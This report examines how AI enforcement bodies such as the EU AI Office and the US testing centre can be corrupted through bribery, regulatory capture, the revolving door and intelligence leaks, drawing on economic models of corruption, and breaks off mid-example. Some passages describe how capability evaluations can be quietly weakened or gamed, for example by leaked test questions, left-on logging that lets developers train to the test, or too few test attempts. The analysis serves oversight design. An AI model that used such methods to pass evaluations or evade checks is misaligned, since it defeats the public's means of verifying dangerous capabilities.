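# Bribery, regulatory capture and intelligence leaks inside AI enforcement bodies

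## What AI enforcement bodies do and where insiders can fail them

An AI enforcement body is a public or state-licensed organisation that tests, inspects, audits or approves AI systems or AI hardware on the public's behalf. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI in late 2023, and the European Union created its AI Office in early 2024. In this report, an inspector is anyone who gathers or judges evidence for such a body, including model evaluators, auditors and officers who trace chip shipments. Inspectors help choose which companies to examine. They also write and run the tests, and judge whether a bad result is serious enough to act on.

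A company under inspection may therefore want an inspector to reveal how the body looks for violations and to use discretion in the company's favour. Regulators of medicines, banks and aircraft have had to guard against both for decades, but the bodies that oversee AI are only starting to do so.

### Bribery, capture, the revolving door and leaks

Bribery means giving an official something of value in exchange for a particular act or omission. A developer bribes an evaluator if it pays them, or promises them a job, to leave a failed test out of a report.

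Regulatory capture is a steady shift in a regulator's decisions toward the regulated industry and away from the public interest. It may involve no crime. If the staff of a testing office talk to developers every week and to hardly anyone else, after a few years they may share the developers' view of which tests are reasonable, even if they are all honest.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees, in either direction. Paul Christiano, for example, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI and by mid-2026 was head of AI safety at the US government's testing centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Such a move can be entirely proper, and a government that wants people who understand these models has few other places to find them. The worry is that staff may bring loyalties to a firm or hopes of a future salary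 into the regulator, or take knowledge of how the regulator works to a firm.

Intelligence leakage means disclosing an enforcement body's monitoring capabilities, or secrets learned during inspections, to someone who should not have them. Monitoring capabilities are what the body can detect and how, including its methods, thresholds, test questions, informants, target lists and schedules. An evaluator who tells a friend at a lab which biology questions will be on the next test has leaked intelligence, even if the friend pays nothing.

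Political interference by a body's own government is a separate problem, although the results can look identical. A president or minister can order a test stopped or a report suppressed, and the order may be legal. In November 2026, PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that a White House office had become an informal recipient of reports from officials at the US testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department. A two-year ban on former inspectors taking industry jobs does not prevent this kind of pressure. The two routes can also combine, since a company that fails to influence the inspectors can lobby the people above them.

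### The bodies and their powers

The US centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), earlier called CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and assessing the AI systems of adversary countries. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports, however, that those three companies' models are also being tested in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic already had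 agreements with the centre, bringing the total to five companies. Tom's Hardware reported that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

CAISSI cannot make anyone act on its findings. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have run tests only days before, and those tests seem to have mattered little compared with a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it had not released the text. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many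 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, or even who has access to it. If the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a test was done in full or softened.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also has no direct regulatory powers, but according to Transformer's figures it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It shares its findings with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and developers have credited it in their safety documents with finding vulnerabilities in their models.

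The European Union is the only place where a body that tests advanced models can also punish their makers. That body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models (models usable for many different tasks) took effect on 2 August 2026. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Office to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. *Article 93* allows the Commission to tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can be fined for refusing access to a model.

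The Office's right to enter business premises comes from *Article 75a*, a 2026 amendment, as printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and not from Article 92. It applies only to AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, and only to those the Office supervises. These are systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Officials may also copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The premises must be in the Union, and the leading American developers have their headquarters elsewhere.

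In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences to export advanced AI chips. Its export-control officers visit buyers abroad, before or after a shipment, to check whether the goods are at the location declared in the paperwork. The bureau can refuse licences, blacklist buyers and impose penalties, so one officer's visit can determine whether a large amount of trade goes ahead.

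Some private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models by arrangement with the developers and have no public authority. Others act for the state. In the EU, certain high-risk AI systems will need an outside assessment before sale. For those that the AI Office oversees, the Commission will assign the assessment to a "notified body", an accredited private assessor. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, this assessor acts on the Commission's behalf but collects its fee directly from the company whose product it assesses. Auditors of company accounts have long worked under a similar arrangement, so this report examines their record later. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, a draft bill would have CAISSI license independent verification organisations, which are private auditors of AI developers, along broadly similar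 lines.

### One inspection from start to finish

The EU has published the most detailed procedure, so an imaginary EU case is the easiest to follow. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a company's newest model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks.

The suspicion could begin with an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, or with an employee's report through the whistleblower tool announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Before it evaluates the model, the Office has to consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, so people in a number of capitals may learn of the plan and could leak it. Worse, someone inside the Office could reveal who the whistleblower is. An official could also take a bribe to ignore the alert, and colleagues would struggle to notice, because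 the Office is free to keep talking to the company instead of opening an evaluation. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* even describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice", so outsiders would struggle to tell at this stage whether the Office had been captured or was being sensibly patient.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission then requests access by sending the company a decision that states the purpose of the request, the deadline and the technical means. Access can range from an ordinary programming interface, through which the tester sends questions and receives answers, to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code and the machines that run it. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own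 employees can reach. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, because a developer could use the logs to find the test questions and train the model to pass them. An official could therefore favour the company without falsifying anything, by requesting only the programming interface or failing to have the logging switched off. An official could also reveal the terms of the decision early, which would give the company extra time to prepare.

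The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before appointing one, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, any earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests and commit to secrecy. The company may object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent. This is fair to the company, but it requires telling the company the experts' names, which someone there could use to offer a bribe.

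A capability test is also unusually easy to weaken. It shows what a model did with the prompts, tools and time the tester gave it, and a more determined tester might have got more out of the same model. An expert who makes twenty attempts when two hundred would be sensible can report a low score without falsifying any numbers. Besides the test questions, the expert may by now have seen source code or weights, which a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would value more than the company under test does.

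The Commission can use the evaluation to demand that the company reduce a risk only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A report that records a moderate concern is not enough, so one evaluator's choice of adjective may determine whether the Commission can act. If the Commission moves toward a fine, it sends the company preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see much of the evidence. Outside lawyers and technical experts it hires can see nearly all of the file without redactions, and they must report any job they take with the company, or with another in the same markets, within three years of the investigation's end. The Commission's internal papers stay closed, so a leaked draft showing which allegations the officials themselves think are weak would be very useful to the company's lawyers.

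The Commission has the most discretion at the last stage, the sanction. It can impose a fine, accept the company's promises and close the matter, or order a recall. In setting a fine, it weighs the gravity and duration of the offence. It can also delay, since it has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. An insider could sell a lower fine, a lenient settlement or a delay. The EU's Court of Justice can raise or cut a fine the Commission has imposed, but this review doesn't cover cases where a weakened file led to no fine.

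In Britain and the United States the sequence mostly stops at the finding. CAISSI cannot approve or forbid a model on its own authority, so a bribe for a favourable verdict buys less there than it would in Brussels. But its staff handle unreleased models from five competing companies, and what they know is valuable to leak whatever the centre's legal powers. In chip inspections, the most saleable secret may be the date of a visit. A buyer who has diverted its chips and learns the date a few days ahead has time to borrow some and fill the racks.

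### How far evidence from other regulators carries over

AI enforcement has little track record yet. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that three months later the Commission was putting further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while campaigners pressed it to move on to evaluations and fines. Corruption cases tend to surface years after the offence, so an absence of bribery convictions in a field this young would be very weak evidence that its inspectors are honest, and no evidence that they will stay honest once the powers are in use.

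Most of what follows therefore comes from drug plants, banks, aircraft makers, nuclear sites, audit firms and arms-control missions. How well it applies to AI enforcement depends on five features of AI.

AI enforcement bodies oversee few firms, which makes it hard to keep staff from growing too familiar with them. A food or drug regulator inspects thousands of sites and can rotate its inspectors among them. CAISSI has agreements with five companies, so it has little room to do this, and an evaluator who falls out with two of them loses a large share of possible future employers. The small number of firms also limits research. Statistical studies of other regulators compare many inspectors across many firms, which nobody will be able to do for frontier AI developers.

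AI enforcement decisions can involve very large sums. The €600 million fine in the earlier example is roughly forty times CAISI's yearly funding, which Transformer puts at about $15 million, and delaying a major release could cost a developer more than the fine. The stakes in bribery cases from other fields are often far smaller. Larger stakes give AI companies more reason to bribe, but they also have more to lose if caught, so they may not bribe more. Which effect is larger is a question for the economic models.

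AI enforcement bodies and companies recruit from the same small pool of experts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission must take an outside expert's recent contracts into account, but the rules don't ban experts with such ties. A ban might rule out many of the people able to do the work. Regulators that can draw on a larger supply of engineers or accountants can be stricter.

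AI changes so fast that a leaked set of test questions may be worthless in a year, when the models have outgrown it, whereas a leaked method for inspecting nuclear sites can stay useful for decades. But the same pace makes inspectors depend on the companies to explain what is new, and that dependence is a common cause of regulatory capture.

The last feature is the presence of rival states. The party that corrupts a bank examiner is nearly always a bank. CAISI assesses the systems of adversary countries and tests American models before release, so the party that wants its secrets may be a foreign intelligence service. Such a service is more patient than a company, can use blackmail or ideology as well as money, and has no licence to lose. Studies of domestic regulators are of little help with that threat. Arms inspectors and intelligence agencies are closer precedents, but fewer cases are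 known and governments keep many of the details secret.

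## Economic models of bribing an inspector

Economists usually model bribery as a bargain that an official accepts if it pays better than honesty. They use these models to find the conditions under which honesty pays better and to calculate how much a given safeguard changes the official's incentives. The models can't predict how many AI inspectors would take a bribe, because nobody has measured the chance of discovery or the size of the offers in this field. The dollar figures in the examples below are illustrative.

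### The wage that keeps an inspector honest

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) makes the best-known argument, which is that a high enough wage can keep an official honest because they would lose pay they couldn't earn elsewhere if they lost the job. Olken's MIT teaching notes, *Corruption Lecture*, reduce this argument to a single decision.

An inspector earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. A company offers a bribe b, and the body has a probability p of finding out. An honest inspector gets w. One who takes the bribe ends up with w + b if nobody finds out. If the body does find out, the inspector loses both the bribe and the job, and is left with v. Honesty pays at least as well when

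w ≥ pv + (1 − p)(w + b).

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides leaves pw ≥ pv + (1 − p)b, and dividing by p gives

w ≥ v + b(1 − p)/p.

The last term is the premium the body must pay over the outside wage. It grows in proportion to the bribe and shrinks quickly as detection improves.

Suppose an unfavourable finding would delay a new model by 60 days, and each day of delay costs the company $10 million. A favourable report is then worth $600 million to the company. If it offers the inspector $1 million and the chance of discovery is 0.1, the pay premium that the inspector would lose along with the bribe if caught has to be $9 million to deter them. If the chance of discovery is 0.5, a premium of $1 million is enough.

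But a company with $600 million at stake has no reason to stop at $1 million.

| Bribe offered | Premium if p = 0.1 | Premium if p = 0.5 | Premium if p = 0.9 | Premium if p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $9 million | $1 million | $111,000 | $10,000 |
| $10 million | $90 million | $10 million | $1.1 million | $101,000 |
| $600 million | $5.4 billion | $600 million | $67 million | $6.1 million |

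Even if the body caught 99 bribes in 100, it would need to pay each inspector about $6 million extra to outbid the largest offer, or about 40% of the American testing centre's yearly budget. A more realistic case is a company offering an inspector on ordinary pay the smallest bribe that works. That bribe is the premium, meaning what the inspector would lose by dismissal, times p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of discovery. An inspector with $200,000 to lose and an even chance of discovery would accept anything above $200,000, which is one three-thousandth of what the company stands to gain.

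The premium should cover everything the inspector would lose over the years they expected to stay, so $100,000 a year for ten years counts as roughly $1 million. The threat of prison reduces the premium needed. If the inspector would give up $5 million to avoid a sentence, the premium in the first example falls from $9 million to $4 million. For a bribe of $600 million at even odds, the premium falls only from $600 million to $595 million.

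Becker and Stigler proposed offsetting the expense of the wage premium by selling the job. If inspectors pay an entry fee equal to the premium, they earn only the market wage overall but still lose the premium if they are dishonest. Taken literally, this would let the state cut detection almost to nothing and make up the difference with larger fees. Olken points out that, after collecting large fees, a state would be tempted to fire honest officials without cause. In AI enforcement, a more obvious problem is that a $9 million fee would exclude nearly everyone able to do the work.

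The probability p is the chance of losing the job, which is harder to raise than the chance of facing an audit. When Olken made audits of Indonesian village road projects certain, an estimated 19% of the money still went missing. The auditors mostly found breaches of procedure, which did not prove theft.

The probability of detection, p, may also depend on colleagues. In one version of the model, Olken sets it equal to the share of officials who are honest. If the premium and the bribe are both $1 million, an official does better by taking bribes only when fewer than half of the others are honest. The same pay scale can therefore sustain either an honest office or a corrupt one. A short crackdown could permanently turn a corrupt office honest, and in a unit of 36 people, a few bad appointments could presumably do the reverse.

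Many people would refuse any bribe, so the usual objection to these models is that they assume everyone has a price. An enforcement body that hired only such people would not need to pay a wage premium. But it can't identify them in a job interview, and a company needs to find only one inspector who would accept a bribe.

### Splitting the decision

Suppose instead that three inspectors must all agree before the body clears a model, and that each would report an offer with probability 0.7. The company must then approach all three, and the chance that nobody reports is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, compared with 0.3 for a single inspector. The chance that the bribe works is lower still, since some who stay silent will refuse the offer.

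This changes the inspector's calculation more than any plausible pay rise. An inspector who accepts a bribe could now be reported by either of two colleagues, in addition to the original 0.1 chance of discovery. If one report exposes everyone the company has approached, p rises to about 0.92, and the premium needed to deter a $1 million bribe falls from $9 million to about $88,000.

Adding inspectors also lowers the penalty needed to deter the company. If we ignore the cost of the bribe and assume it works whenever nobody reports it, a company that stands to gain $600 million by bribing a single inspector would be deterred only by a penalty above roughly $257 million. With three inspectors, a penalty of about $17 million is enough.

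By the same reasoning, larger stakes make bribery more likely unless penalties grow faster than the gains. If the gain and the penalty both grow tenfold, the gamble is as attractive to the company as before. But the company can now afford a bribe ten times as large, while the inspector still risks losing the same career.

The figure of 0.027 assumes that the three inspectors decide independently. If they always act alike, because they all follow the same manager, the chance of silence returns to 0.3 and the extra two inspectors add nothing. Suppose instead that their decisions are only partly linked, with a 0.2 chance that the manager is corrupt and suppresses every report, and that otherwise each inspector reports with probability 0.875. Each inspector's overall chance of making a report that counts is still 0.7, but the chance that none does is about 0.20, more than seven times as high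 as under independence. Hiring more inspectors could never bring it below 0.2. Giving inspectors a way to report outside the chain of command would do more good.

A briber can also try to lower the price of a vote by convincing the voter that the others have already been bought. The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried this on jurors, according to testimony discussed in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*. A juror who believes the rest of the jury has been bought thinks their own vote will change little, and will sell it for less.

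*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes an extreme case of this idea. Three neighbours vote on a property developer's plan that all of them dislike. The developer promises each one a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the harm if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour is then a penny better off voting yes whether or not their vote is decisive, so all three vote yes. Because the plan needed only two yes votes, no single vote was decisive, and the developer pays just three pennies for approval.

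The trick works under any majority rule short of unanimity. If clearing a model takes every vote, each yes is decisive and the company owes all the compensation it promised, which is a good reason to give each inspector a veto. Dal Bó also assumes that the briber can see the votes and will keep an illegal promise, and that members care about the outcome but not about how they themselves voted. An inspector who has to sign a false report probably does care how they voted. Dal Bó recommends secret voting where members care mainly about the outcome, so that the briber can't tell whose vote was decisive. Open voting is safer where members mainly fear being seen to vote the wrong way.

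A veto also lets one stubborn or malicious inspector hold up a safe model. Splitting a decision protects the verdict, but it means that more people know the test questions. If each of three people has an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is nearly 6%.

### Rewarding inspectors for what they find

Another approach is to pay inspectors more when they find something. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) set up the standard model. A principal (here, the enforcement body) employs a supervisor (its inspector) to watch an agent (an AI company). The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would hurt the agent, and the agent can pay the supervisor to hide it.

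The body can prevent the deal by paying the inspector at least as much for damaging evidence as the company would pay to suppress it, but this is not feasible with $600 million at stake. The body can also reduce what the company loses when the evidence comes out. If a bad finding led to a ten-day retest instead of a 60-day delay, the inspector's silence would be worth at most $100 million to the company. A waiting period for every new model, whatever the inspectors found, would also leave them with less to sell. However, a smaller penalty also gives the company less reason to build a safe model.

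Tirole's result assumes that the inspector can hide evidence but can't forge it, and that the inspector and the briber both keep their secret bargain. In practice they may not keep it, since neither can go to court if the other cheats. Forgery matters more for AI, because an evaluator who can weaken a test can also skew it to make a model look worse than it is.

An evaluator can also agree not to look for evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore this risk if monitoring costs are low and monitoring is likely to find something. Capability testing often meets neither condition. An expert who makes too few attempts has no evidence to hide, so a reward for handing over evidence would help only if it were large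 enough to make the expert want to look.

Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, focus on the inspector's effort. Their inspector monitors pollution from a factory and needs a reason to work at it. A bribe can be such a reason, since an inspector who finds nothing cannot collect one. Surprisingly, they find that a heavier penalty for corruption may increase pollution, probably because it reduces what the inspector hopes to gain by looking. They still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. They propose making rewards for reporting more profitable than bribes.

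The result depends on the inspector working only for money and on nobody else being able to see how hard they work. The first assumption is doubtful for people who turned down industry salaries to do the job. The second is reasonable for AI testing, though it could be weaker at a body that keeps full logs of its evaluators' work.

More seriously, *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) shows that rewards of this kind encourage officials to frame the innocent, even though they reduce bribery. An evaluator who earned a bonus for each dangerous capability found could keep adjusting the prompts until a harmless answer looked alarming. The evaluator could also use that power to extort money from a company whose model is safe. A modest bonus for findings that a separate team reproduces would be less dangerous, but it would be far smaller than the bribes in the table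 above.

### Making inspectors' incentives unpredictable

A briber has to know roughly how large a bribe an inspector will accept. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that an enforcement body can save a lot of money by hiding this amount.

Suppose a company gains $10 million by breaking a rule and loses $30 million if the inspector reports it. The enforcement body has a 0.5 chance of discovering a false report, in which case it sacks the inspector. In this model, a sacked inspector keeps the bribe, so inspectors will accept any bribe above half of what the job is worth to them. If all inspectors have the same pay, the job must be worth $20 million to each for the cheapest bribe to use up the company's entire gain.

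Now suppose that only one inspector in three has a job worth $20 million, that the others have nothing to lose, and that the company can't tell them apart. A tiny bribe will succeed two times in three, but the one-in-three chance of a $30 million penalty cancels out the $10 million gain. A bribe big enough to sway every inspector costs $10 million, the same as the gain. Either way, the company does no better than if it obeyed the rule, and the average cost per inspector has fallen from $20 million to $6.7 million. Spreading pay over a range, in the proportions that Ortner and Chassang derive, would bring it down to about $3.8 million.

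Few bodies could defend setting colleagues' pay by lottery. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying the scrutiny instead, which leaves the mathematics unchanged and matters little to an honest inspector. The body would secretly repeat some evaluators' tests but not others'. New York police did something similar in Operation Ampscam, when officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Such a sting would be difficult in AI, where the experts are few and tend to know one another.

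The savings depend on the company not knowing which inspectors are being checked. Unchecked inspectors could tell the company, but Ortner and Chassang argue that they do better by pretending to be closely watched, because they can then ask for a larger bribe. The company therefore has little reason to believe what any inspector says about being checked. A leaked list of rechecks, however, would show the company whom to approach, and in a small office several people might have seen the list.

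Ortner and Chassang raise the main objection themselves. Inspectors already differ in ways that only they know, such as how much taking a bribe would trouble their conscience, and adding more uncertainty can then help the briber. Suppose most inspectors have strong scruples, so that each increase in the bribe wins over more of them than the last. If the body relaxes scrutiny of half its staff and tightens it for the rest, the relaxed half may gain more bribe-takers than the other half loses. Whether secret rechecks help therefore depends on facts about the staff that the body doesn't know.

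Counting reports of violations before and after the change does not show whether it worked. More reports may mean more violations or more honest inspectors, and Ortner and Chassang prove that the number of reports can rise or fall whether actual violations rise or fall. They recommend comparing inspectors who face different incentives under the same policy. If the closely watched inspectors report more violations, watching more inspectors closely will reduce crime. This comparison works for an agency with thousands of inspections, but a body that tests a few dozen AI models a year would need a long time to collect enough data.

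### Threats combined with bribes

The models so far assume that an inspector who refuses a bribe is no worse off than before. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) drop that assumption in *Plata o Plomo?*, whose title, Spanish for "silver or lead", is the choice that drug cartels gave Colombian judges. The paper treats lawsuits and smear campaigns as threats, along with violence.

If the risk and guilt of accepting a bribe are equivalent to losing c, and the punishment for refusing is equivalent to losing t, an official accepts any bribe b for which b + t ≥ c. An inspector who would want $1 million to bury a finding will do it for $300,000 if refusing means a lawsuit that would cost them $700,000. Threats make bribes cheaper, so companies with less to gain can afford them. They also discourage good people from taking the job, because a threatened official is worse off whether they give in or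 not.

In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 had resigned. An AI company is unlikely to use violence, but it has the resources to threaten officials with legal action. In Argentina, banks found it easy to start legal action against the officials who regulated them, and in 2002 the head of the central bank asked for immunity. He resigned when Congress refused. An AI evaluator who has signed secrecy agreements with several companies is similarly exposed to legal action.

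Dal Bó and colleagues find that legal immunity for officials reduces corruption where courts are weak, because it mainly protects honest officials from false accusations, but that it mainly protects corrupt officials where courts work well. For American and European bodies, paying the legal costs of inspectors sued by companies therefore looks better than giving inspectors general immunity.

Their result assumes that officials believe the threats. Officials may doubt them in a country with a free press and working courts, where a company that attacked an inspector for refusing a bribe would risk exposing the bribe. A lawsuit carries less of that risk, since the public can't easily tell a malicious one from a genuine one. A foreign intelligence service beyond the reach of the courts has even less to fear.

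Threats also weaken the case for splitting decisions. If fear of retaliation cuts each inspector's chance of reporting an offer from 0.7 to 0.4, the chance that all three stay silent rises from 0.027 to 0.216, even if they decide independently. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study cases where a wrongdoer can credibly threaten likely whistleblowers, and propose that the authority's response reveal less about whether anyone reported. If an AI body opens some investigations at random and doesn't always act at once on a report, a company under investigation can't be sure that anyone informed on it. But some true reports will then go unanswered for a time.

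## Models of capture without a bribe

Most lawful ways for an industry to capture a regulator require no agreement between a company and an official, so safeguards against bribery do little to stop them.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The best-known account is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the state runs it mainly for the industry's benefit.

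Suppose a weaker safety test would save five AI companies $80 million each but cost each of 300 million people $2 in expected harm. The change would do more harm than good, since the public would lose $600 million and the companies would gain $400 million. But hardly anyone would spend an evening reading about test protocols to save $2, while each company would be willing to spend a few million dollars on lobbying. Five companies can also agree fairly easily on how to share the expense, whereas in a group of millions nearly everyone leaves the work to somebody else.

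Stigler also argued that industries usually want the state to protect them from new competitors. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, while a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners. They preferred quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new firm that entered the business. Similarly, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

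A captured AI body might therefore be strict. Tests that cost $50 million per model would be a nuisance to the largest developers but would put a small rival out of business. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, similarly argues that large firms can afford to prove a drug safe far more easily than small innovators can, even if the requirement does more good than harm overall.

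Stigler's own statistics gave his thesis only weak support. He tried to explain when American states began to license 11 occupations, using each occupation's size and concentration in cities. For ten of the 11, these two factors explained less than a fifth of the variation between states. A critic writing in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Powerful consumer and environmental groups emerged in the 1970s, and Peltzman and others revised the theory so that officials could balance several interests.

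The argument also depends on each person's loss being small or hard to see. *Corporations and Regulators* (Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam, 2013) contrasts food poisoning, where deaths would quickly expose an official who had protected the producer, with complex financial derivatives, which few members of the public understand. AI testing is currently closer to derivatives, though a serious accident could change that.

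### An agency that knows more than the politicians

Stigler said little about what happens inside an agency. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, start from the fact that an agency knows more about a company than the legislature does. Their model extends the supervisor model Tirole published in 1986.

Suppose a monopoly's cost of providing a service is either $80 million or $100 million, and the legislature can't tell which. The legislature has to let the company collect $100 million, because a high-cost company would otherwise close. A low-cost company can then keep the extra $20 million. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low, and its silence is then worth $20 million to the company.

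The company can reward that silence with something other than cash. In a 1988 working-paper version, Laffont and Tirole list the alternatives: later jobs, personal friendships, help through elected politicians, and no public criticism of the agency. Such favours usually cost the company more than they are worth to the officials. If each $1 of benefit to the officials costs the company $4, it can give them at most $5 million worth of favours for its $20 million. The legislature can therefore keep the agency honest by offering it $5 million for reporting the truth. Rules that make favours harder to deliver reduce the reward needed, so they are useful even when they can't stop the favours.

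In AI, the hidden fact might be how easily a company could fix a problem. If a company tells ministers that removing a dangerous capability will take a year, and the testing body knows it would take a month, the body can help the company by saying nothing.

In the model, the agency can do a group a favour only by hiding information, so the groups with influence over the agency are those that benefit from the legislature's ignorance. A developer that wants a finding buried would therefore have more influence than campaigners who want it published. The result would be weaker for AI testing, since an evaluator could also exaggerate its findings, which campaigners might welcome. Laffont and Tirole also assume that the legislature serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification.

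### Depending on companies for information

An agency can also mislead the public because others have misled it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) describes one version, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". American agencies must consider everything that outsiders submit about a proposed rule, so an industry can overwhelm them with complex material that only its experts have time to master.

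In *Rethinking Regulatory Capture*, Agrell and Gautier (2012) contrast the bribery and revolving-door models with one based on information. Gathering information about a company takes effort for the regulator, while the company can supply it with none. An AI enforcement body that would need six weeks to test a model may be tempted to rely on the developer's own results, which are ready on the first day. The developer can then influence the body's judgment without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to run and which results to put at the front of the report.

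AI bodies are especially exposed to this because they need the developer's permission or cooperation even to access the model. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe the two main obstacles to regulating AI: governments lack technical knowledge, and they fill the gap by leaving technical standards to industry, although many of those standards involve choices that belong to the public. They propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. This would make the regulators' income depend on the companies they oversee. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover.

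Albino and colleagues recommend keeping regulators and companies apart because, in their model, frequent contact makes collusion possible by letting each side learn whether the other will return a favour. But an evaluator who never speaks to the developer may miss the AI model's most dangerous capability. Giving the enforcement body its own experts and computers would reduce its dependence on companies without cutting contact. If its decisions changed once it could check the companies' claims, its earlier decisions had probably relied too heavily on those claims.

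### Cultural capture

Kwak, a law professor, argues that regulators may favour an industry because of how they feel about the people in it. He calls this cultural capture and describes three causes. People tend to trust members of a group they identify with, to defer to people of higher status, and to adopt the views of people they know socially.

An evaluator might feel all three influences in one meeting. The company's representative may have studied in the same laboratory as the evaluator, may be a famous researcher who earns five times as much, and may be a personal friend. The evaluator could sincerely believe they had accepted the company's technical argument on its merits.

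Kwak draws on laboratory experiments to support this. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, researchers named some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. These experiments show that group membership and status affect how people treat one another in small games, but they don't measure how much either affects an official who has months to study a question and colleagues who will check the answer.

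His evidence from regulators is more anecdotal. In 2010, staff setting up a new American consumer protection agency visited a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's main regulator, which kept staff there. An embedded evaluator, a government inspector stationed inside an AI company for long periods, would be in much the same position.

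Regulators' sense of identity can also help them resist industry influence. Many people join the US Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment, and Kwak suggests that this helps explain why observers often cite it as an agency that industry has not captured. The people an AI enforcement body recruits, and what they think the job is for, may therefore matter as much as how often they meet developers.

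Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from plain ideology. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, since people always have several reasons for what they believe. An evaluator who thinks a test is too strict may be right, may have always thought so, or may have absorbed that view from friends at a lab.

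### Two predictions about the revolving door

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to go easy on it. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call a well-paid later job an "implicit bribe", which a company can use where open bribes are too risky. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a job can work better than a bribe because everyone can see it.

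In one model, a company wants approval for a product that might be unsafe. Suppose the product is worth $100 million to the company and has a 10% chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, less than the product's value, so a government with no further information should approve it. An expert looks for evidence of danger. If the expert finds some and keeps quiet, the government approves the product, just as it would if there were nothing to find.

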